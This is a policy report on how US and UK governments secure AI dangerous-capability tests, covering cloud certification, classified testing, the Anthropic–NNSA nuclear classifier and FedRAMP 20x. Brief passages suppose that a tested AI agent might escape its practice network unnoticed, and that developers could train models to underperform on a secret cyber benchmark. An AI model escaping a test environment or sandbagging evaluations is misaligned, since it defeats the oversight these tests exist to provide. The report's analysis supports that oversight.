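Departments can assess a cloud provider against the NCSC's 14 cloud security principles. Pinsent Masons, which lists them all, says they date from the 2014 reform and have changed little since. Each principle sets an aim. One is that a malicious customer should not be able to reach another customer's data. Others concern the screening of the provider's staff, the security of its suppliers and the records it gives customers of who has accessed what. The provider can meet each aim in its own way, unlike under a FedRAMP baseline, so the department has to judge whether the provider's approach is good enough.

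Certificates help with this judgement but don't settle it. The UK government's *Cloud security guidance* treats the lowest level of STAR, an industry register, as no better than the provider's own word, and the higher levels as independent validation. Even when a provider has a certificate for the international standard ISO 27001, a qualified person should check that its scope covers the principles the provider claims to meet. For example, a certificate that covers only the head office's payroll system would not show that the systems used by the testing team are secure.

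According to the fourteenth principle, customers can undermine a secure service by using it badly. This principle comes closest to covering the hacking half of the test, where the danger is the team's own AI agent, a risk no provider can take responsibility for.

The department uses the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) for its own organization and systems. Waller (2025), in *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, dates the framework to April 2018, when its main users were operators of essential services such as energy and water. Its four objectives cover managing risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them and limiting the damage. Each objective has principles, and each principle has outcomes that an assessor can look for. The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* lists one principle on planning for response and recovery and another on learning lessons under the last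 objective. The record of changes in the NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025) quotes one outcome from the previous version, which is that an organization's board leads security management and sets it out clearly in its policies. Version 4.0 came out in August 2025. Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government* lists better coverage of AI-related cyber risks among the new version's four major changes, along with stronger requirements on monitoring and on hunting for intruders.

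Departments used to assess their own cyber security without independent review. Since April 2023 they have gone through GovAssure, which the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes. The Cabinet Office's Government Security Group first agrees with a department which Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) outcomes it needs to achieve, given its role, its IT systems, the likelihood of attack and the risk it is willing to accept. The department then assesses its most important systems, independent reviewers check the assessment, and the department and the Group agree a plan to fix the worst problems.

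The UK government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) is a mock review published as a template. It covers a "Test system" at the "Ministry of Ministries" in the 2025-26 round and is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. If real reviews carry the same marking, outsiders cannot compare departments' results. A more important limit for the testing team is that departments put forward systems critical to their most important services, so a cloud environment for a three-week AI test might never be put forward.

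New systems also fall under Secure by Design, which aims to build security into a service from the start. Guidance 1.5 says only that OFFICIAL services "could" follow its principles. The National Audit Office reported that the officials in charge did not expect it to start improving services across the whole public sector until 2026.

### When harmless records add up

A bank of evaluation questions can be more dangerous than any single question in it, a problem that British guidance calls aggregation. The 2013 policy mentioned it in one paragraph, but Guidance 1.5 now has a section on it that distinguishes two forms. Records can accumulate, so that a thief gets more of them, or the links between records can reveal something that no single record contains.

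The team's 200 biology questions could do both. Suppose each question, without its expert answer, describes a laboratory difficulty that any specialist would recognize from published work. Someone who saw one question would learn almost nothing, but if they saw all 200, sorted by stage and difficulty, they would learn which obstacles the government's specialists think matter and in what order they arise. If they also had the model's scores, they would learn which obstacles an AI system can already help to remove, and the links between questions, stages and scores would be more useful to an attacker than the questions themselves.

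Under the guidance, combining records does not usually change the classification of each one, and a department should not usually need to classify the collection above its parts. However, new information that arises from linking the records may need a higher classification. A department can also add markings, strengthen technical controls or process the most sensitive part on a higher-tier system.

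The team could leave single questions in the question bank at plain OFFICIAL, so the outside specialists who write them can keep working as they do now. The complete bank would be marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and have a short access list, a record of every download and a block on bulk copying. The index that connects questions to stages and scores is the part most likely to justify SECRET, and it is small enough to keep on a separate system. If the team put everything on one system, that system would need at least the highest classification of anything on it, much like the American high water mark.

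The guidance doesn't say how many harmless records make a sensitive collection. It tells users who are unsure to ask their security team, and two teams could easily disagree about whether the same set of 200 questions is sensitive.

### Data held overseas

The UK government's *Multi-region cloud and software-as-a-service* (5 February 2025) says that departments may store and process OFFICIAL data abroad, including data marked -SENSITIVE, if satisfactory legal, data protection and security practices are in place. It says it restates existing policy. The government's *Cloud guide for the public sector* (2023) had already said that no government policy directly prevents departments from using cloud storage in any specific country, and that each department must make its own risk-based decision.

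Under the cloud guide, data on a server in London counts as offshored if the provider's engineers in another country can access it. A team that chose a British data centre to keep its questions in the UK would also have to ask where the provider's support staff are based.

In the invented test, the safeguards-off model may stay on its American developer's machines, in which case the team would have to send its questions there. In the United States, it is unclear whether the developer would first need a FedRAMP authorization. No similar doubt arises in Britain, where the department decides whether to trust the developer with the questions. If the questions are marked -SENSITIVE, the department may also need permission from whoever wrote them.

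Departments could still be barred from offshoring information that relates to or supports national security. Pinsent Masons reported before June 2018 that Cabinet Office guidance prohibited this. The 2025 announcement doesn't repeat the ban, but it was presented as changing nothing, so a careful team would ask whether the ban still applies before sending questions about biological weapons abroad.

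### Fast decisions and uneven security

The case for leaving risk decisions to departments is that a department can act as soon as its own risk owner is satisfied, without waiting for a provider to finish a central process. It can also accept a small company's unusual service for a short test if the risk seems worth taking. This should be faster than the American route, although that is inferred from the rules, not measured.

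One department's risk decision does not bind any other department. American agencies, by contrast, must presume that the assessment behind a FedRAMP authorization is adequate. The British reform of 2014 had the slogan "Assure, Choose, Reuse", but the Digital Marketplace described reuse only as an intention that one buyer's risk managers could draw on another's work. According to Digitalisation World's *Further changes likely to hinder G-Cloud adoption at local government level*, which reports a cloud company's complaints, the old central accreditation had spared suppliers from certifying again for each organization. Pinsent Masons likewise warned that buyers might insist on their own accreditation every time. Neither source counts how often that happened. If a second department wants to run the testing team's questions on the same cloud, it can read the first department's file but must then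 make its own risk decision from the start.

Departments have also lost some discretion. The 2013 policy let them apply controls "above (or below)" the baseline according to local risk, but since 2023 they may go above it but not below.

The National Audit Office criticized how departments had used their freedom in a January 2025 report, which looked only at systems at the OFFICIAL level. In GovAssure's first year, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. Several basic controls were weak across departments, including tracking equipment and software, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack. The Government Security Group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high. Before GovAssure, it had estimated from departments' own reports that 25% of government organizations met the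 minimum standards in 2022, but the auditors considered that figure limited and subjective.

In that first year, departments chose systems for their importance, and the scheme left out "legacy" systems, the old ones that are hardest to defend. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and gave 63 of them the worst risk rating. The results may therefore make security across government look better than it is. They are also a poor guide to a new cloud environment built by a specialist AI team, which has no legacy equipment and may well be better run than average. They don't show that central accreditation would have produced stronger systems. But the weakness in monitoring is directly relevant to the hacking tests, because a team that can't see unusual traffic on its network won't notice an AI agent leaving it.

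I would give most weight to the staffing figures.

 

In 2023-24, one in three cyber security roles in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, and 70% of the specialist security architects in post were temporary. Many departments had no one experienced enough to decide whether a provider's unusual design met a broadly worded principle, though an understaffed department can still work slowly through a fixed list of controls. Some departments had also significantly cut their security improvement programmes since January 2023 to pay for other priorities.

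The National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025), a guide for audit committees published in October, said that significant gaps persisted in critical areas. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), published on 6 January, said that the government could not achieve its target of making all government organizations resilient to known methods of attack by 2030. The plan set up a Government Cyber Unit with more than £210 million of central funding and promised clear targets and standards by April 2027. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the minister said that the government had to move away from a model in which organizations act alone.

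The unit and AISI are both part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's permanent secretary now owns cyber risk across government, but each department remains accountable for its own security and so still decides where to run a particular test.

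## Tests that need classified knowledge, 2023 to 2026

FedRAMP covers only unclassified data, and British departments can freely choose an ordinary commercial cloud only for data classified as OFFICIAL. Some dangerous-capability evaluations exceed those limits. A government team can ask a model about nuclear weapons on an office computer, but the people best able to mark the answer know things that the law forbids them to reveal.

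### How marking an answer can reveal a secret

American law restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it until the government removes it from the restricted category, a principle often called "born secret". On most other subjects, information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the category Restricted Data. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) gives the later definition, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

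Private work can also fall into the category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the Energy Department may classify information that a private person generated without a government contract, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide personally and in writing. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though the author said he had used unclassified sources. The government won a temporary order, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. It is unclear how the law would treat a chatbot that pieced together a weapon design from published physics.

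Government physicists who grade such a chatbot's answers have a clearer problem. Under the 2013 regulation, authorized holders of Restricted Data "shall not confirm or expand upon" the technical accuracy of classified information in the public domain, and the current Code of Federal Regulations still has a "no comment" policy. A physicist who marks an answer correct in an unclassified spreadsheet could therefore break the rule even if the model took every word from the internet.

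The rule makes sense for AI tests because a model with its safeguards off can produce any number of candidate answers to a weapons question, and an attacker would struggle to tell which would work. Marking one answer right or wrong reveals at most one bit, but ten well-chosen marks could in principle pick out one candidate from 1,024. An overall score reveals far less than a set of marked answers, but the team still has to do the marking somewhere secret before it can release a score.

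No equivalent law covers biology or hacking, so an official has to decide whether to classify the experts' answers or the test results. The usual reason to classify them would be that the questions draw on intelligence, such as knowledge of where a foreign weapons programme got stuck.

### Hosts for classified tests

A team that puts such a test on a computer needs a different kind of host. The main differences look like this.

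| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with Restricted Data as an additional category | SECRET and TOP SECRET |
| Network | Separate from unclassified networks, with controlled transfers between levels | Separate from OFFICIAL networks, with controlled transfers between tiers |
| Rooms | Approved for the level; certain intelligence material needs a specially built room called a SCIF | Approved for the tier |
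| People | Clearance and a need to know | Security Check for regular access to SECRET, Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET |
| Company premises | Facility clearance | Facility Security Clearance |
| Permission for the system | An agency official, under rules for national security systems | Formal accreditation, which the government requires at these tiers |

The American rules for these systems changed in June 2026, when President Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The committee's four members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA). The committee sets the security baselines. Unless it decides otherwise, NIST's standards remain the minimum, so the controls that the testing team knows from unclassified work still apply. The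 NSA's director sets requirements for encryption and for "cross-domain solutions", the equipment that moves data between networks at different levels. Each agency head remains accountable for the agency's own systems.

The committee's older instruction 1253 handles the invented team's power-supply problem better than the unclassified rules do. It keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate, so a system that holds dangerous answers doesn't automatically need the strongest protection against outages. However, the 2026 memorandum ordered a review of all the committee's existing instructions.

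Civilian agencies may also have trouble finding a suitable cloud. The same memorandum called for a report within 90 days on providing them with cloud services at Secret and several kinds of Top Secret, with help from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads and houses the government's nuclear testers. The defense impact levels already allow commercial clouds to hold Secret information, but a Commerce Department team can't start work just by renting one.

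The gap between tiers is larger in Britain, where the 2014 reform left nothing between OFFICIAL and SECRET. A team whose biology answers are slightly too dangerous for OFFICIAL has to meet all the SECRET requirements in the table at once. Departments therefore have a practical reason to argue that borderline material is OFFICIAL, although there is no public evidence of how often AI testers have done so.

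If a classified network has no outside connection, the developer has to hand over the weights or run the model in a government-cleared facility. The government then has to protect the weights from theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. If testers train a copy further on Restricted Data, they would presumably have to treat the new weights as Restricted Data too, and could never return that copy to the developer.

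### Clearances and the researchers who can't get them

In both countries, an employer or government body has to sponsor a researcher's clearance application, so the researcher usually needs the job first.

The United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens. Agencies can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to some classified information, but not to Restricted Data, for which the Energy Department has its own clearances, called Q and L. British vetting depends more on residence. Applicants for a Security Check have usually lived in the UK for at least five years, and applicants for Developed Vetting for ten, because investigators need a history they can check. Some posts also require British nationality.

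Published security clearance times are long compared with the life of an AI model. In late 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most American background investigations, reported that the fastest 90% of cases took about eight months from start to finish for Top Secret clearance and four to five months for Secret. UK Security Vetting has worked to targets of 25 days for a Security Check and 95 days for Developed Vetting, but the National Audit Office found in January 2023 that it had been missing the Developed Vetting target since 2021. None of these figures is specific to AI researchers.

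Suppose the invented team's only expert in model fine-tuning is a Canadian who moved to Washington last year. She can build the test software and practise on unclassified questions, but she can't be in the room when the secret test runs. If the model behaves oddly during the test, a cleared colleague has to describe the fault to her without revealing the question. Hiring a citizen instead would solve this after about eight months, but the developer may have released a newer model by then. A government testing team therefore needs to have cleared staff before any particular test requires them, and it must choose them from a smaller pool than a private company does.

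In October 2024, the White House used National Security Memorandum 25 to tell defence, energy and intelligence agencies to address the shortage of AI specialists by using faster clearance procedures where appropriate. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders special pay and hiring powers and a reserve of outside AI experts, and suggests helping companies vet their own staff. Its public text sets no target for clearance times.

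### Claude and the nuclear administration

The best-documented classified AI test is a partnership between Anthropic and the NNSA. Anthropic says it began in April 2024 and that NNSA staff tried for a year to get dangerous nuclear information out of its Claude models "in a secure environment". Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds that the two had been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Neither Anthropic nor Axios gives the location of the computers or the classification of the individual sessions.

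After the tests, Anthropic needed to know which conversations to worry about, but the NNSA couldn't share the secrets that made them worrying. NNSA staff wrote a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

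Anthropic didn't want to give users' conversations to a national security agency, so its staff used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. The labels recorded whether a conversation was worrying, not whether its physics was right, which may be why the two sides could exchange them.

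Anthropic announced the results on 21 August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were benign, and no false alarms in 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

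Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter in use, because almost nobody who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is building a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 nuclear conversations are real attempts at misuse and that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it catches 94.8% of the attempts, it will flag about 95 of them along with 999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in ten is real. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, it did flag harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system that reviews groups of flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless.

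The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic didn't say how many it caught, or whether the published percentages came from prompts it hadn't used to refine the classifier. The announcement also included no findings about Claude itself from a year of NNSA testing, so the public has no answer from that work on how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

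### TRAINS and the orders of 2026

The NNSA's work began under a broader plan. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and other threats from AI. A year later, the White House's Memorandum 25 made the Commerce Department responsible for unclassified testing of models before release, except for nuclear risk, which it assigned to the Energy Department. The NSA was to develop rapid classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NNSA was to build systems to host classified and unclassified nuclear tests, including tests that used Restricted Data, and to find technical and legal ways to move companies' models onto them quickly. The Energy Department had to complete a first evaluation within 180 days, and within 30 days of receiving the model.

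For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum called only for a pilot project and a roadmap for classified evaluations. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons research, a risk when government scientists ask an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

On 20 November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding partners as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop test methods and run joint exercises. A taskforce suits this work because the biologists, nuclear physicists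 and classified computers belong to different agencies.

NIST (2026) listed the same small group of TRAINS members in March, along with a goal of passing findings to national security agencies, but by May the taskforce had, at least nominally, participants from more than ten agencies. CAISI's own national security tests at that point covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, which left nuclear testing with the Energy Department. NIST noted that the testing agreements CAISI announced in May support work in classified environments, but that doesn't show how many classified tests have taken place.

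The taskforce's position became less certain in June, when NSPM-11 rescinded Memorandum 25, which TRAINS had been set up to carry out. The rescission removed the public requirement for annual nuclear assessments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and a burden on American adoption of AI. NSPM-11's public text doesn't mention TRAINS, CAISI or nuclear tests of AI models. The NNSA may well have kept testing, since it still has the staff and expertise, and NSPM-11 provided for a classified annex that could cover the subject.

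That month, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. People familiar with the matter said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. If the halt on publishing became permanent, outside researchers would see much less of CAISI's work.

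Companies may also assess their own models against the classified cyber benchmark that the June order called for, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A company can do that directly only if it has cleared staff and a cleared facility. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that the voluntary framework was going ahead with its standards still classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the government had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

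The case for this secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber benchmark would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and companies could train their models to score below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and technical staff. An extra assessor would take time out of a government review that lasts at most 30 days, but it would let someone outside the NSA check the marking scheme without publishing it.

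### Commercial models on classified networks

Several companies have announced models for classified government networks. Microsoft put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a disconnected top secret cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by nuclear weapons laboratories. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. OpenAI announced an agreement covering the Defense Department's classified networks in February 2026. Some of these models may since have been replaced.

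Nearly all of this is for ordinary work, such as analysing intelligence, writing software or helping weapons scientists with calculations. The NNSA's work with Claude is the clear public exception. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies, and to plan high-security computing facilities and an AI test range. The range could host dangerous-capability evaluations, but the memorandum describes it only as serving "national security use cases".

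A model that already runs on a classified network might be the wrong version to test, although testing it there would be convenient because the weights are in place and the system is approved. A capability tester wants the developer's newest model with its safeguards off, while an intelligence analyst needs one that follows instructions reliably and knows the agency's documents. A good score from the analyst's version is weak evidence of how much the public release would help a criminal.

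The rules for testing also differ from those for ordinary use. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for listed reasons, which include "test and evaluation arrangements". A department could therefore stop using a company's model for its own work but keep testing it as a possible threat.

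### Unclassified proxies

Classified testing is slow and hard to staff, so evaluators have good reason to build an unclassified proxy that imitates the secret test without containing its secrets. For nuclear weapons, a team might use physics problems from other fields that require similar calculations and have published answers. The Canadian specialist could work on the proxy, the developer could keep its weights and study every failure, and a second laboratory could repeat the test. CAISI already has agreements giving it access to outside organizations' private test sets, so it doesn't have to write every unclassified question itself.

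The proxy's score may predict the secret test's score poorly, even if the two matched well for earlier models. For example, three older models might score 20%, 40% and 60% on the proxy, and 10%, 22% and 31% on the secret test. If a new model then scores 85% on the proxy, a straight line through the earlier results predicts about 45% on the secret test. The real score could be much lower if the new model had memorized the proxy's published answers. It could be much higher if the model had worked out a step that stopped all three older models, which is the change the government wants to detect.

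Including more models would make the comparison stronger, but each must be run on the secret test, so somebody still has to build and staff the classified host. The comparison may also be classified, because it shows which models got past which obstacles. Developers and outside researchers would then have to trust the proxy without seeing the evidence for it.

Closer imitation doesn't fully solve this, because a proxy that copied every difficult step of the secret problem would reveal those steps to a reader. Whoever writes the proxy has to leave something out, and the omitted parts are likely to be the ones that matter most. The false alarms from Anthropic's classifier are a small example of a similar gap, though they concern a filter and not a model's weapons knowledge. Tests with artificial prompts had not revealed that a week of ordinary news could cause them.

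A proxy is still useful for deciding which models to put through classified testing first. The team should set the threshold low, since an unnecessary classified test wastes some weeks of scarce staff time, while a missed one could let a dangerous model through. It should also run the classified test on a few low-scoring models, because otherwise it will never find out how many dangerous models the proxy has missed.

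## FedRAMP rewritten, 2025 and 2026

A team that builds an unclassified proxy, or keeps part of its test off the classified network, will usually want to run it on a certified commercial cloud. When Young's 2024 memorandum directed FedRAMP to make many more of these available, the program was already struggling with its backlog. FedRAMP's review of its fiscal year (FedRAMP, 2025) described "a program operating in crisis" in October 2024. Nearly 90 services were waiting for authorization, final reviews took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the next twelve months. FedRAMP had a reason to emphasize these problems, since the review also argued for its reforms, but trade groups and members of Congress had been making similar complaints since 2023.

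GSA announced the replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. The older route continued alongside it as Rev5, named for the revision of the NIST catalogue it uses.

### Evidence from a running system

A Rev5 package is mostly prose, whereas a provider under 20x reports against Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure cloud service should be able to do. FedRAMP introduced the first draft of the indicators as "an abstraction layer" that summarized the NIST controls. An undated online guide, *FedRAMP 20x Implementation*, counts 56 indicators at Low, compared with 156 controls in the old baseline. One indicator can cover several controls, so the lower count doesn't mean that 100 requirements were dropped.

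Restricting Network Traffic is one of seven indicators that FedRAMP now requires even for its lowest class. Under Rev5, a provider would have described its firewalls in its system security plan and included a diagram of its boundary. An assessor would have read that description, interviewed an engineer and checked a sample of the firewall rules, typically once a year. If somebody loosened a rule the following month, it could have stayed loose until the next assessment unless a vulnerability scan happened to catch the effect.

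Under 20x, providers choose how to verify their services. For example, a provider might write a program that retrieves every server's current network settings from the cloud platform, compares them with an approved list and saves the result as structured data. The file might show that 1,198 of 1,200 servers comply and list the two that don't. The provider could run the program every hour. When it applies for certification, its package must show the state of the service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days.

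This check would cover only the provider's network. In the hacking half of the invented test, the team builds a practice network inside its own account. The provider could therefore score 1,200 out of 1,200 even if the team had left its AI agent a route to the internet.

FedRAMP has since applied the same thinking to services that stay on Rev5. Most of them scanned for known software flaws once a month. FedRAMP (2026) called that "insufficient" in June, after the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ordered agencies to rank flaws by how exposed and exploitable they are. Providers must now assume that attackers can exploit a flaw automatically unless there is evidence that they can't.

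Some indicators are harder to check automatically. For Reviewing All Training, another of the seven, a script can count how many employees finished a course but can't measure the course's quality. FedRAMP's standard *20x Key Security Indicators* (May 2025) claimed only that evidence "can often be derived automatically from technical configurations".

### Two pilots and a record year

The first pilot tested 20x at the Low impact level. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025, and FedRAMP reports 12 initial authorizations from them. FedRAMP had reviewed only 13 of the 26 by the end of the phase, so most of those not authorized were still waiting for review. *FedRAMP 20x Implementation* wrongly treats the 12 authorizations as a "46% success rate" and concludes that 20x is no easier than the old route. FedRAMP has said little about what weak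 submissions lacked, beyond remarking that submissions ranged from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing".

For the second pilot, at the Moderate level, FedRAMP required companies to present their approach before taking part. By the end of March 2026 it had granted 8 initial authorizations from 14 submissions and said more would follow. FedRAMP gives no reasons in its timeline why the other six had not been authorized, so 8 out of 14 isn't a pass rate either.

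The largest group of participants in the first pilot sold software for managing compliance, and the first three picked for the second were a data-streaming service, a training platform and another compliance tool. These companies were unusually skilled with this kind of evidence, ran relatively ordinary systems, or both, so their results are a limited guide to how well the indicators would suit a service that runs frontier AI models.

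FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, nearly three times its plan, and cleared the backlog. Automated evidence can't explain the total, because 131 of the authorizations came through Rev5 and only 13 through 20x. According to FedRAMP's own review, the increase came because managers moved nearly the whole staff onto the backlog, and the FedRAMP Board told reviewers to check that agencies had the information they needed to judge a risk, instead of trying to remove every risk themselves. This was a sensible response to a long queue, but it means a 2025 authorization may have had a lighter central review than a 2023 one, which leaves more for the agency official to check before signing an ATO.

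The program did this while its budget was shrinking. A temporary supplement from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, had run out. FedRAMP began fiscal 2026 during a federal hiring freeze, with nearly ten full-time posts empty and somewhat fewer empty on its only contract. It called hiring and keeping staff its biggest risk. In May 2026 it advertised for a first group of four lead engineers, according to its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

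### Priority for chatbots

FedRAMP had tried to prioritize AI services once before. In *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), GSA expected up to twelve AI services to get an early start on the normal process, but FedRAMP took down the prioritization framework's page in January 2025 after a presidential order on rescissions.

The second attempt began on 18 August 2025, at the urgent request of the council of federal chief information officers. FedRAMP (2025) limited it to services that offer "conversational AI engines designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers". A service also had to meet five conditions:

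- business features such as single sign-on, access based on a user's role and real-time analytics
- a guarantee that anything a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council
- availability through GSA's main purchasing schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance

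The conditions suit an AI assistant for civil servants' office work. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization*, a vendor's guide, reads them as excluding AI security tools and AI features inside other software. A platform for testing dangerous capabilities would presumably be excluded too, since it is not designed for routine use by federal workers.

FedRAMP names one product on its list of prioritized services, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which joined on 2 September 2025 and was due to finish at Low by early November. It missed that date, at least partly because the government shut down from 1 October to mid-November. In an open letter that December (FedRAMP, 2025), the program's director, Pete Waterman, told the Board that three AI services, which he didn't name, had qualified for priority and would probably finish at Low in January 2026.

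*OpenAI FedRAMP Moderate for Federal Agencies* (2026), a post on the personal blog Tooweeks, reported in April that OpenAI had a Moderate authorization covering ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. If this is correct, it matters to evaluators, who mostly work through an API. Because a blog post is weak evidence, a team should confirm the listing on FedRAMP's public marketplace before moving federal data.

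### The Consolidated Rules

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. They replaced scattered guidance documents with short statements of what a provider must, should or may do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a law firm's summary, explains that "certification" replaced "authorization" to stop people confusing FedRAMP's finding with an agency's authorization to operate (ATO). The rules also replaced the three levels with four classes.

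| Class | Old name | Position under 20x in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry class | Open to applicants since 3 August |
| B | Low | Open since 31 August |
| C | Moderate | Open since 31 August; FedRAMP announced the first full certification on 2 November |
| D | High | Not open; pilot expected in January 2027 |

Class A is a starting point for companies that intend to move to a higher class. The applicant must have passed another recognized assessment in the past year, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit, which is common among software companies. It must also address the seven indicators and a list of other rules, but having the package independently checked before submission is optional. FedRAMP made an existing assessment an entrance requirement even though it had noticed in the first pilot that no participant wanted to reuse an audit of this kind.

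A provider needs no agency sponsor on the "program" route, which Young's memorandum had made possible. AI companies therefore no longer have to find an agency willing to sponsor a service that the agency can't yet use. FedRAMP also opened a temporary version of the route under Rev5 to companies that already held a preliminary status called FedRAMP Ready and to companies whose sponsor had dropped out. FedRAMP (2026) had proposed this temporary version partly for providers that unexpectedly lost sponsors in 2025.

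The remaining dates come from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), except the December 2026 deadline and those in 2028, which come from *Time for a Change* (2026), an alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | FedRAMP stops accepting submissions for FedRAMP Ready |
| 10 August 2026 | The temporary Rev5 routes without a sponsor open, for Classes B and C |
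| 7 December 2026 | The new rules on finding and fixing software flaws bind every certified service |
| 1 January 2027 | The Consolidated Rules as a whole become mandatory, with grace periods for some parts |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications |
| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end |
| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications expire |

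Companies have made the labels harder to interpret. Anecdotes (2026), a compliance software firm, announced on 30 June that it had achieved "FedRAMP 20x Moderate (Class C) Certification", four months before FedRAMP announced the first full one. Both statements can be true, because Anecdotes took part in the pilot. FedRAMP has removed the original twelve-month limit on pilot certificates, but holders must show steady progress towards the full rules or lose their certificates. Since 21 October, FedRAMP has marked pilot certificates as such on its marketplace, so a testing team can see which kind an AI service holds.

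### Waiting for Class D

The invented team rated its biology answers High, so it needs Class D. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal from September 2026, describes the class as suitable where a breach could cause "catastrophic harm, including loss of life", which is close to the team's reason for choosing High. FedRAMP wants the new class to give more assurance than the old High baseline and to include an added indicator theme on foreign ownership and control. It expects few commercial services to invest in the class fully.

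Under the September plan, companies were to apply for the pilot in the first week of December and deliver final packages by 17 March 2027. But *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a page updated on 29 November by the assessment firm Lazarus Alliance, reports that FedRAMP has delayed the pilot until January 2027, that this phase will run until at least June, and that new dates are due by mid-December.

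FedRAMP capped the pilot at ten services. Each needs a full Class C certification, including AI services that came in through the priority scheme. After the pilot, a provider would normally have to hold Class C for six months without corrective action before moving up to Class D. Counting from the first full certification, the earliest date for a provider that isn't in the pilot or otherwise exempt would be late April or May 2027. The final Class D rules would appear only in the next edition of the Consolidated Rules.

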